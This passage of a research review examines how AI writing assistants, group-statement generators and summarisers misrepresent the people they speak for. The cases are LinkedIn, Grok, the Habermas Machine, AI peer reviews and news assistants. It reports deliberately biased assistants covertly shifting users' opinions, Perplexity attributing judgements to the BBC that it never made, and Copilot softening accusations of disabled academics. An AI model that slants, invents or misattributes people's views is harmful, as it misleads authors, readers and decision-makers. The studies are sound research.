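Light users' essays and answers resembled those of people who had no AI, but the published transcripts show that a model can supply the ideas even when the author does most of the writing. One light user asked the model how money leads to happiness. The model's list included basic needs, less stress, experiences and freedom, and the user wrote an essay arguing that money leads to happiness through these things. Another asked for help with a draft, and the model suggested that the real question might be whether happiness requires financial stability. The final essay takes up this question and repeats the model's suggested conclusion almost word for word, with "perhaps" added. The paper prints only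 part of the draft, so the writer may already have had the idea.

### How texts can become both more extreme and more neutral

Röttger and colleagues found that AI made people seem more extreme, which is compatible with Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that people who relied on AI produced more neutral essays.

The models in the two studies had different information about what the writers thought. In Röttger's study, every model received a stance in some form, even if it was only a number, and a model that has been told which side to take can argue for it firmly. In the essay study, people could give the model only the question, and a model that hasn't been told its user's view may well set out both sides. The woman's neighbour would probably get a rousing post from "keep the school open" and a balanced one from "write something about the school closure".

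The studies also measured different things. Röttger's readers placed each opinion on a scale, and the researchers averaged how extreme the opinions seemed. Abdulhai's judge sorted essays into three categories. Average extremity and the number of neutral texts can both rise at once. Suppose four villagers mildly support a proposal, at 60 on a scale where 50 is neutral. After AI assistance, two of their texts are rated 50 and two are rated 80. The average distance from neutral has risen from 10 to 15, and the number of neutral texts has risen from none to two.

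Finally, Röttger compared each person with themselves, while Abdulhai compared people who chose to rely on AI with people who couldn't use it. If those who relied on AI were less decided to begin with, their essays would be more neutral even if the model strengthened every view they gave it.

Researchers could test the first explanation by giving the same people the same question and varying only whether the model learns their stance before it writes. Neither study did this.

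### Whether the author's own view moves

Comparing texts can't show whether a writer changed her mind while working with an AI system. To detect that, researchers have to measure her opinions separately from the text.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large experiment of this kind, in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, much as email programs do. The researchers secretly instructed the assistant to argue in favour of social media with one group and against it with the other. It ran on a version of GPT-3 that companies have long since replaced.

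People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue in its favour, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Few participants simply accepted whatever the assistant suggested. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without using any suggestion and took 11.5% entirely from the assistant. People who finished quickly followed the assistant more closely, but even those who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences clearly leaned towards the assistant's position.

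The researchers then asked everyone, in a survey without the assistant, whether social media was good for society. Of those who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. In both directions, the effect was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by convention. Few participants noticed the slant. When the assistant argued against their own view, 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% when it agreed with them.

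Jakesch and colleagues consider three ways this could happen. The suggestions might have contained persuasive arguments, but then people should have changed their views gradually, and their posts leaned towards the assistant's position from the first sentence. People might have wanted to go along with the assistant as they would with a person, but their comments gave little sign of this. Or the suggestions might have interrupted people's thinking and led them to write things they then took to be their own opinion. The researchers think this third route played at least some part, but the experiment couldn't separate the three.

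The researchers didn't ask for people's opinions before the task because they worried that people who had just stated a view would stick to it. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the difference between them is still good evidence that the assistant affected what people said in the survey. But the study can't show how many people changed an existing view and how many formed one on the spot.

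Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, on issues including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the second experiment used GPT-4, and the researchers had recorded the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks earlier. After people wrote with a biased assistant, their opinions moved towards its position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale.

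People who read the arguments as a fixed list changed their opinions less than people who were shown them as suggestions while writing, so the arguments alone don't account for the whole effect. Opinions shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, as Scientific American also reported. Their shift can't have come from feeling bound by the model's words after putting their names to them.

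In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when a biased AI assistant suggests text as they write. They had 19 people write about social media with such an assistant, based on GPT-3, and then talk through a replay of their session. They also analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions. The writers often started judging a suggestion before they had finished working out an idea of their own. They then focused on whether they agreed with the suggestion, and often went on to develop the idea it contained.

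In the records, people who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even when Bhat and colleagues accounted for text that people had accepted directly. This fits the idea that suggestions influence which topics people write about. But some of the link could run the other way, because an assistant continues what the writer has already typed. Someone leading up to a point about loneliness will tend to get suggestions about loneliness.

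In the experiments on opinion change, the researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided. In Jakesch's study, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested took the intended side. Ordinary assistants have a weaker and less consistent slant, so these studies show that a biased assistant can change its users' opinions, but not how much ordinary assistants change them. It is also unclear how long the changes last.

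### What an author's approval shows

Writers may approve a text that states what they already thought, but they may also approve one that has changed their view or one they have barely read. These experiments give some idea of how well approval distinguishes the first case from the other two.

Röttger's results put a rough limit on how much an observer can learn from an author leaving AI text unedited. Readers' impressions changed more than twice as much when the model had only a rating to work from as when it rewrote a full paragraph. If authors were good at catching such changes, they should have edited the paragraphs based only on a rating far more often. But they left more than 70% of the AI paragraphs untouched for every kind of input, so the share left untouched can have been at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as high for one kind as for another. If an observer initially thinks a paragraph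 is equally likely to have come from a bare rating or from the author's full text, learning that the author changed nothing can raise the probability that it came from the full text from 50% to at most 59%.

Leaving a text unedited is weak evidence that a writer approves of it, because editing takes effort. Stating a preference between paragraphs takes little effort, and writers still chose the AI version more than half the time for every kind of input, including when the input was only a number.

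A defender of approval could reply that writers are entitled to decide how they come across. People have always asked more articulate friends to help with their letters, and a villager who knowingly accepts sounding a little too sure in exchange for being clear has made a reasonable choice. People's general views about AI may also be a poor guide to what they want from a particular text. This is a good defence of the villager's right to send the letter, but the councillor needs to know how much the villager cares and will read the extra certainty as real. If most villagers make the same choice, the council will think the whole village is surer than it is.

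Röttger and colleagues also think these changes probably come from training models on human ratings. If so, approval may be especially weak evidence for AI-written text, because that training in effect teaches models to produce text people approve of. People will then tend to approve the text whether or not it says what they meant.

Writers can feel in control of a text even when an AI's suggestions have influenced it. Those whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt fully in charge because they could always edit their texts, and they didn't notice that the suggestions had influenced what they wrote about.

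A writer's approval of a text is least informative when the writer's view has changed. In the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, some people rejected every suggestion and typed every word themselves. They could have truthfully said that the text expressed their view, because it matched the view they held by then. The researchers could detect the change only because they had asked these people for their views weeks earlier.

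## Restating the values of a group

A one-page summary of letters from two hundred villagers can accurately describe the values of the village as a whole while misrepresenting those of every person in it.

### Ten villagers

Suppose the clerk has only ten letters, and in each the writer states how much extra tax they would pay each year to keep the school open. Five people would pay £100 because the council promised the founding families that the school would stay. A sixth would pay £100 because her son uses a wheelchair and can't get to the next nearest school. The other four would pay nothing and want the school to close so that the money can go to home care for the elderly.

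The average is £60, so a system might write, "Residents would pay about £60 a year to keep the school." It might instead report only the larger side's view, or describe the split. The table shows how much each version differs from what the ten people wrote.

| Line in the digest | Average error, counting direction | Average size of error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Residents would pay about £60" | £0 | £48 | £60 |
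| "Residents would pay £100" | £40 too high | £40 | £100 |
| "Six would pay £100 and four would pay nothing" | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The first line has no directional bias, but it is wrong about all ten people. The second leaves out the views of four of them, but its average error is smaller because it is exactly right about the other six. So either line can score better on a test, depending on which error the test measures.

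A system could also write, "Residents support the school as long as costs stay low." Nobody wrote anything like this, so the system would be reporting an agreement that doesn't exist, even though it sounds like a sensible middle position.

Even the third line leaves out the mother's reason. Only one letter in ten gives it, so a summary that allots space by how many letters give each reason will drop it early, even though it may be the one the council most needs to know.

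If the ten villagers met and settled on £60, the figure would misrepresent nobody, because a compromise is supposed to differ from what each person wanted. But a proposed compromise can mislead a councillor who mistakes it for a report of the villagers' views and concludes that they agreed all along.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system for writing compromises is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of about five.

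Each member first writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the software counts the predicted rankings as votes to choose the leading drafts. The members then rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, which the members also rank. Both models were versions of Chinchilla, which is now several generations old.

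Meaning can change at each step. If none of the drafts includes the mother's reason, choosing between them can't restore it. If the second model misjudges somebody's preferences, it casts a vote they wouldn't have cast. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, accept that this may happen more often to people who write in non-standard English or have trouble explaining their views. They also note that the original system had no special mechanism to make the drafts cover the range of opinion. The criticism stage therefore matters a great deal, because it lets people say what the draft left out.

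In 75 groups, the researchers trained one member to act as a mediator and promised them a bonus for statements that the group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional mediator. In separate groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68% of cases.

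To find out whether the system neglected minorities, the researchers used embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line from one side of the issue to the other, then calculated how much weight each statement gave to each side. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. The minority's views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so criticism seems to have moved the statements towards the minority.

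This is good evidence that the system didn't simply side with the majority. But a statement can give each side exactly its proportional weight and still be wrong about everyone, as the £60 line is (0.6 × £100 + 0.4 × £0). Knowing that a text falls between two sides doesn't tell us whether it describes both or blurs them together, or whether it keeps anybody's reasons. The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to rate the statements. The outsiders thought the machine's statements captured the majority view better than the human mediators' did, but found no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority.

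### What a group's preference shows

After each round, the researchers asked members which text best expressed their current perspective. In 66.6% of cases, members chose the final group statement over the opinion they had written themselves.

Part of the explanation is that some people had changed their minds. In 30.1% of cases, they said they had moved closer to the group, but in 60.3% they said their view hadn't changed. Combined with the 66.6%, this means that in at least 26.9% of cases (60.3 + 66.6 − 100), people said both that their view hadn't changed and that a statement written for five people expressed it better than their own words.

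They may have been right to prefer the AI text, since they had only five minutes to write. But Röttger and colleagues found that individual writers had a similar preference, even though the AI text gave readers a less accurate idea of those writers.

People can also prefer a statement for reasons other than how accurately it represents their views. The machine's statements were longer than the human mediators', although members still agreed with the machine's more after the researchers controlled for length. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a statement because they think it came from a fair process, even if it doesn't fully match their own view. This isn't a problem when the goal is a compromise people can accept. But if the council wants to know what ten people think, it can't learn much about what each of them gave up from their acceptance of a joint text.

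Reading the statements also brought the groups closer to agreement. The gap between the shares of members on the two sides widened by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read each other's opinions didn't converge. A statement that exaggerates a group's agreement may therefore become more accurate after the group has read it. The convergence may come from the procedure and not from AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won.

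Some critics disagree that AI systems should aim for agreement. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe argues that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, and that a system built to maximise consensus may work against people's freedom to reason together. Others accept the aim but want better protection for minorities. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) suggests that the AI system could use a voting rule that gives every group of voters power to block statements in proportion to its size.

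The tests covered only small groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that a larger version might produce short, bland statements, and that people would struggle to check whether a summary of a thousand opinions included invented ones. They propose seating a thousand residents at a hundred virtual tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, then combining the statements in two further stages. Residents could inspect every stage, which would make errors easier to find.

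But this arrangement is also a chain of restatements, so it could lose a minority view that a single pass would catch. Suppose 200 of the thousand want the money spent on home care, and two of them sit at each table. If each table's statement leaves out points that only two people made, home care never reaches the second stage. A system that read all the opinions at once would find home care in 200 of them.

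### From public statements to training principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the American public how an AI chatbot should behave and trained a model on the answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

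They used the votes to sort people into two opinion groups and gave each statement a score:

consensus score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other, so a large group can't outvote a smaller one. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the statement scores 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly accurate. Multiplying the shares protects a minority that the software recognises as a group, but when there are two groups of several hundred people each, thirty people with an unusual concern have no such protection.

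The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public list would contain 95 ideas, the same number as the principles Anthropic already used, rather than basing it on a view about how much agreement is enough.

Three researchers then merged similar statements, and the team reworded them as instructions for training. Although people did this rewording and tried to change as little as possible, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". A chatbot can meet the original standard while still being blunt, but under the new version it has to choose the most respectful answer available, even if that answer is worse in other ways.

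The procedure also collected little information about how people would trade one value against another. Participants voted on each statement separately, so someone could support both respect and honesty without saying which should win when they conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. The published procedure includes no step in which participants approve the finished principles.

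The resulting model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on language and mathematics. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its list.

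### Asking each person to confirm the wording

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a method called moral graph elicitation. A chatbot asks a participant what matters in a difficult situation, such as advising someone about abortion, and writes up the answer as a "values card". The participant checks whether the card states their value correctly. Participants then judge whether one card is wiser than another for the same situation. The moral graph is the record of these judgements.

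In a trial with 500 Americans, participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards, and 89% felt the process represented them well. They also said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them. This benefits them, but it means their approval can't show whether a card recorded a value they already had or helped to form it.

The graph handles minorities differently from an average or a vote. The mother's card about her son would start with one supporter, but it could still rank above more widely held values if villagers who had never thought about wheelchairs judged it wiser than their own. A moral graph therefore isn't a record of how many people hold each value.

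A group can also publish several statements instead of one. If the ten villagers published two, they would not need the £60. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), a system that used GPT-4o produced five statements about abortion, chosen to represent participants in proportion to their numbers. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The researchers assigned each participant to a statement, and most participants said it captured their view accurately.

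Later projects used these methods outside the laboratory. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes how language models condensed many statements into a short list of collective ones for Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. This took a few hours, whereas negotiating such a text can take months. The AI wording was a draft for participants to discuss in further rounds of dialogue.

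### Summaries of public consultations

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the largest test of whether people recognise their views in an AI summary. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated how well a summary of the first group's opinions represented it.

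The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge model, which then scored summaries by 18 models. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48, but the correlation for the best general-purpose model was lower, at about 0.20.

For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected a thousand new opinions each and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from most people's. All the models were worse at representing the writers who thought it did. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. It almost disappeared when the researchers picked people at random instead.

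A second method used software to find opinions unusual in content, and most models represented those less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. The two methods picked out almost entirely different people. Many who felt they were in a minority had written ordinary opinions, often with phrases such as "I'm not sure". The people with unusual ideas, such as the one who thought that tariffs would restart conversations about race, mostly didn't know their ideas were unusual. So a council that wants to protect minority views can't find them just by asking people whether they hold one.

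The gaps could have appeared even if the summaries were fair. If six people in ten support a school, a proportionate summary will give more words to their view and so resemble their letters more closely. The judge may also give lower scores to hesitant or odd opinions regardless of what is in the summary. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing minority participants the summary of their own group's opinions and asking what it left out.

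People can feel heard without anyone having restated their views. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested VoicesView, a tool that summarises comments from council meetings and cites the original comment for each point. Among 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle, the share who agreed that local government heard their own voice rose from 28% to 46% after they used it. Using the tool didn't add their views to the record. They read what others had said, and more of them then thought that the speakers cared about the same issues. The rise may be a real improvement in how people see their council, but it doesn't measure how faithfully the tool restates people's views.

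In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants linked feeling heard to being able to express themselves and seeing how the process had used their contributions. A participant who can see how a contribution was used can also notice if it was misstated.

### Models that speak for people without asking them

Some researchers and companies ask a model what a certain kind of person would say instead of asking such people themselves. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) give two reasons why this may misrepresent a group. Text that mentions a group often comes from outsiders, so a model may reproduce what others think of the group instead of what its members think. Training also rewards likely answers, so a model tends to repeat the typical reply and lose the differences among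 members. They compared four models, including GPT-4, with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups and found signs of both problems.

For the villagers, this would mean asking a model to answer as "a mother of a disabled child". The reply might describe the struggle and gratitude a stranger would imagine, when the actual mother's point was that the bus had no ramp. Ten replies to the same request would probably all portray her in much the same way.

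*DOCKET* (2026) compares AI-written feedback on proposed American regulations with real comments from organisations and individuals, and finds that the AI feedback agreed least with comments from labour. In cases at the federal workplace safety agency, for example, the agreement rate was 0.42 for labour and 0.53 for the other groups. These rates cover only the fifth to a third of AI output that addressed the same issue as a real comment.

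The models may not have caused the difference. Real comments from other cases at the same agency agreed with labour only 14% of the time, compared with 23 to 36% for each of the other groups. Perhaps hardly anyone agrees with labour. Either way, an agency that consulted a model instead of the public would hear less of labour's case.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of models replaying people's discussions reached more agreement than the people had. The task was a reasoning problem, so the result may not apply to disputes about values. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) checked simulated citizens against surveys and a real deliberative poll, and found that matching a population and changing one's mind through discussion are separate properties. Choosing agents whose initial opinions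 match the population's therefore isn't enough to ensure that they change their minds as people do.

In a milder version, described in *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), an agent on a public website interviews its user, stores what it learns, and later joins debates while the user is away. Opinions that agents wrote from stored notes were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews, and these may have concerned different questions. It still suggests that an agent without a specific answer from its user writes what the model would say anyway.

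Low and colleagues also compared ways of combining the agents' opinions into one statement. They conclude that statements close to everyone's view tend to be generic and that specific ones lose support. But they didn't ask the users whether the statements represented them, and their two AI judges disagreed sharply. When statements written under an instruction to be specific were compared with an ordinary summary, GPT-5.4 mini chose them as more representative in 26% of clear-cut comparisons, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 87%.

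Users can read and correct everything their agent writes, and the site emails them each week about the action most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been content with what they read or may never have looked. When a user corrects the agent's notes, the change affects only later debates, not the opinions the agent has already given in that person's name.

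## Deployed systems and reported cases

Outside researchers can seldom compare a LinkedIn post with the draft that an AI system rewrote, because usually only the post's author and LinkedIn have the draft. Researchers instead rebuild a product and give it their own texts, or they take finished texts and infer how people produced them. Both approaches come closer to everyday use than most of the experiments above, but they often leave more doubt about what caused a change.

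### LinkedIn's rewriting tool

For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool that rewrote members' draft posts with AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues designed their rewriting experiment to imitate this kind of tool. Because they used their own prompts and a range of models, their results show how such a tool can affect an opinion but don't establish how LinkedIn's tool affected its members' posts.

On 30 July 2026, LinkedIn announced that it would remove the tool and introduced a button for reporting posts that read like low-quality AI text (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). A recent study by Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, had classed 40% of long posts and 30% of short posts on LinkedIn as entirely AI-generated. Many of those posts may have come from ChatGPT or other outside systems, so removing one tool won't necessarily change the figures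 much.

Hari Srinivasan, LinkedIn's chief product officer, said people used AI because it made them feel more confident about posting. He promised to replace LinkedIn's AI writing tool with one that "proofreads your words, but does not change your voice", according to Social Media Today's *LinkedIn offers the option to report AI slop*. He gave authenticity and quality as reasons for the change and didn't say the tool had changed anyone's opinions, so its removal isn't evidence that it did.

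LinkedIn also plans to tell authors privately when readers think a post sounds inauthentic. The woman with the village school could then learn that her post sounds machine-written, but a reader who doesn't know her can't report that it overstates her support for higher taxes.

The replacement, Post Proofreader, became available to paying members in September. It marks each suggested change in the draft, and the member decides whether to apply it. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader*, describes its function as somewhat similar to the old tool's and sees the new name as partly a rebranding. The name doesn't guarantee that the tool will preserve a member's meaning, since one of the clearest reversals in the student essays came from a request to correct grammar. But because the changes are marked, members have a chance to notice such a reversal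 before they post.

### Grok's explanations of other people's posts

On X, readers can ask Grok, xAI's AI system, to explain a post. The feature, "Explain this post", gives them a few bullet points of background. It doesn't alter the post, but it could change what readers think of the author. If the woman's neighbours used it on her post and got three points on how much small schools cost, they might conclude that she hadn't considered the money.

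Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026) tested whether these explanations favour one side on abortion. They reconstructed the feature rather than collecting explanations that X had shown to its users. They inserted a post's address into the prompt that X has published and sent the result to Grok 4.1 Fast through xAI's API, with web search and X search switched on. The paper doesn't give the dates of the runs.

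The posts came from the same 2016 collection used in the rewriting experiment. The researchers kept only posts still online, with at most one per account, which left 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok explained each post five times, in three bullet points each time, which gave 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, then labelled each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

In explanations of pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the author's side and 10% opposed it. In explanations of pro-life posts, more than half supported the author's side and only 4% opposed it. With three claims per explanation, a reader who asked about equal numbers of posts from each side would see pro-life claims at least one and a half times as often as pro-choice ones.

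The researchers measured the imbalance in two ways:

support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

opposition bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-choice post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-life post)

The support bias shows whether Grok backs pro-life authors more often than pro-choice ones, and the opposition bias shows whether it contradicts pro-choice authors more often than pro-life ones. Both would be zero if Grok treated the two sides alike. A regression estimated the support bias at 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38) and the opposition bias at 0.04 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08). As in the rewriting experiment, the regression allowed for repeated results from the same post. Grok favoured the pro-life side mostly by agreeing with its authors, and only slightly by contradicting pro-choice authors.

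### The instruction behind the imbalance

X's prompt gives Grok four guidelines for a good explanation: include only relevant and interesting context, avoid stating the obvious, challenge mainstream views where necessary, and use scientific evidence. The researchers reran the procedure four times, leaving out a different guideline each time, to find out which ones mattered. They calculated each guideline's effect as the bias with all four present minus the bias without that one.

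The guideline about relevant context made claims more neutral, and the one about scientific evidence made them less neutral. The third guideline reads, "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of who disapproves.) Adding it to the other three produced many more pro-life claims and fewer pro-choice and neutral ones.

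| | With all four guidelines | Part due to the third guideline | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support bias | 0.24 | 0.20 | about 0.04 |
| Opposition bias | 0.04 | 0.05 | about −0.01 |

Without the third guideline, neither bias was clearly different from zero. No other guideline significantly increased both.

This comparison is more convincing than the first result alone because every run used the same posts. The 39 pro-life posts may have differed from the 39 pro-choice posts in ways unrelated to their stance on abortion. For example, if the pro-life posts made more factual claims, Grok would have found more evidence to cite in their support. But such differences can't by themselves explain why the imbalance nearly disappeared when one sentence was removed.

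However, the test removed the whole guideline, so it can't show which part was responsible. In its summary, the Oxford Internet Institute, where several of the researchers work, attributes the imbalance to the phrase about challenging mainstream narratives. That is plausible, but the word "based" might matter just as much. Researchers could find out by deleting one phrase at a time.

It's also unclear why the guideline favours the pro-life side. Perhaps Grok treats support for abortion rights as the mainstream view and so looks for evidence against it. If so, the guideline should shift explanations on other topics in different directions, depending on which view Grok treats as mainstream. The audit covered only abortion, so it can't test this.

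The real feature may also differ from the reconstruction, for instance if X adds instructions that it hasn't published. GPT-5.4 may have mislabelled some claims, since it judged single sentences. Its instructions also gave a statistic about the safety of abortion as an example of an argument for abortion, so a claim labelled as taking a side could still be true, relevant background. The study didn't check whether the claims were true, and no readers took part, so we don't know whether the explanations changed what anyone thought of an author. The Oxford Internet Institute's account includes no response from X or xAI.

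Even so, the audit identifies a cause, which the rewriting experiment couldn't do. In that experiment, models from several companies tended to move posts about abortion towards supporting it. Grok's explanations leaned the other way, mostly because of one line in the instructions X wrote. The two results don't conflict, because the tasks are different. But they suggest that a council couldn't predict a product's slant from tests of its underlying model, because whoever writes the product's instructions can add or remove a slant.

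### Peer reviews written with AI

Scientific conferences ask researchers to review each other's papers and recommend which to accept. A review expresses values as well as beliefs, because the reviewer has to decide what makes research good. One reviewer may care most about clarity, and another about whether others can reproduce the results.

Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Pangram's detector had classed nearly 16,000 of the conference's 75,000 reviews (21%) as AI-generated. The reviews and scores are real, but nobody observed how the reviewers wrote them.

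The researchers chose about 9,000 papers that had one review classed as entirely human and another as entirely AI-generated. Because both groups of reviews cover the same papers, any higher scores in the AI reviews can't be explained by those reviews having gone to better papers. GPT-4o then identified the kinds of strengths and weaknesses that reviewers mention and labelled each review with the ones it contained.

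| What the review commented on | Difference |
|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | Human reviews 32% more likely |
| Clarity, as a weakness | Human reviews 58% more likely |
| Relevance of the research | Human reviews 32% more likely |
| Reproducibility | AI reviews 136% more likely |
| Scalability (whether a method still works on larger problems) | AI reviews 84% more likely |

These differences are relative, and the absolute ones can be modest. Human reviews praised clarity 17% of the time, so the AI reviews must have praised it about 12 or 13% of the time. The AI reviews' greater length can't fully explain the differences, because it should have raised the figures for every criterion, and those for clarity and relevance were lower.

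In the body of the paper, the average score was 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones. This difference of 0.3 points, or about 7%, is smaller than the full point reported in the paper's summary, but it could still matter to submissions near the cut-off for acceptance.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that language models distort the decisions of scientific institutions. Their data are consistent with this but do not rule out two other possible explanations.

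One problem is that the detector makes mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge. Random mistakes would put some human reviews in the AI group and make the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector caught every AI review but also flagged 1% of human ones. About 600 of the 16,000 flagged reviews, or roughly 4%, would then be human, which would hardly change most results. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse. If the detector tends to flag human reviews that use stock phrases about reproducibility, it will create part of the difference that the researchers then measure. Even a few hundred such reviews could matter for a criterion that reviewers rarely mention.

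The other explanation is that reviewers chose whether to use AI. Those who did may have been busier, less experienced or less interested in the paper. A reviewer who has only skimmed a paper can't say much about how clearly it explains its method, but can always ask for more details to help others reproduce it. Such a reviewer might have written a similar review without AI, and might have been more generous with the score too. Comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't rule this out, because the reviews still come from different people.

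Some of these reviewers may also never have formed a judgement for the AI system to change, and the finished reviews look much the same whether they did or not. Some may have read the paper closely, decided on a score and asked a model only to write up their notes. If the write-up left out their complaint about clarity, it misrepresented them. Others may have pasted in the paper and submitted whatever came back. The model then supplied a judgement the reviewer hadn't made, which is bad for the conference but doesn't distort a view the reviewer held.

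Abdulhai and colleagues argue that reviewers had good reason to be careful because senior researchers in their field could see their names. That makes it less likely that reviewers submitted text they strongly disagreed with. But a reviewer who checks an AI-written review for errors may easily accept every sentence and not notice that the review omits their biggest concern.

To separate these explanations, a conference could randomly assign reviewers to work with or without AI, and ask them all to record their main praise and criticism before they start writing. The organisers could then check whether the finished reviews still reflected each reviewer's criteria. An easier but weaker approach would be to compare the same people's reviews from before and after they began using AI.

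### News assistants and borrowed judgements

In a BBC study published in February 2025, journalists reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news, and checked the answers against the articles they cited. In one answer about the Middle East, Perplexity cited the BBC but described Iran as having shown "restraint" and Israel's actions as "aggressive". The answer attributed these judgements to a respected source that had not made them, which is the reverse of dropping the source of an opinion when summarising it.

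The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union followed this with a larger study in October 2025, in which 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers. Their criteria included whether an answer separated opinion from fact and whether it added its own editorial judgements. The best-known result is that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. That figure also covers factual errors and missing or misleading sources, which were the most common problem, so assistants attributed an opinion to someone who didn't hold it in far fewer than 45% of answers.

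### Testimony turned into administrative language

On the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, Frankowska-Takhari, an accessibility specialist at the publisher Springer Nature, described how a summary changed the moral weight of what people had said. She pasted excerpts from two published studies of disabled academics into Microsoft Copilot and asked it to summarise the key themes. She then compared three statements from the excerpts with lines from the summary.

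| What a participant said | Copilot's summary | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "I was kicked out of my doctoral program when I was diagnosed with schizophrenia." | "identity disruption and emotional strain" | Anything the university did |
| "It's very much you're on your own." | "administrative barriers and the burden of self-advocacy" | The complaint that no support system existed |
| Academia "presumes that you're able to put in a 60-hour week" | "cultural norms of overwork and inflexibility" | The criticism of what universities assume |

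Frankowska-Takhari calls this "moral compression". In her view, the summary contained no factual errors and kept the themes, but turned accusations against institutions into descriptions of difficulties. The change could easily affect how a university responds. A dean who reads about "administrative barriers" may order simpler forms, while one who reads that a student lost her place after a diagnosis should want to know who decided that and why.

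The comparison is a little unfair to Copilot. Frankowska-Takhari had asked for themes across all the excerpts, so a line of the summary may condense several passages, but she paired each line with a single statement. The summary also kept some of the criticism of universities, mentioning stigma, systemic barriers and a lack of institutional support. A request for "key themes" encourages abstract language, and a researcher given the same request might well have written something similar, since academic reports often use words like "barriers" and "challenges". The post includes no human summary for comparison and doesn't name the model behind Copilot. Frankowska-Takhari presents the exercise as exploratory, not as an evaluation of the product.

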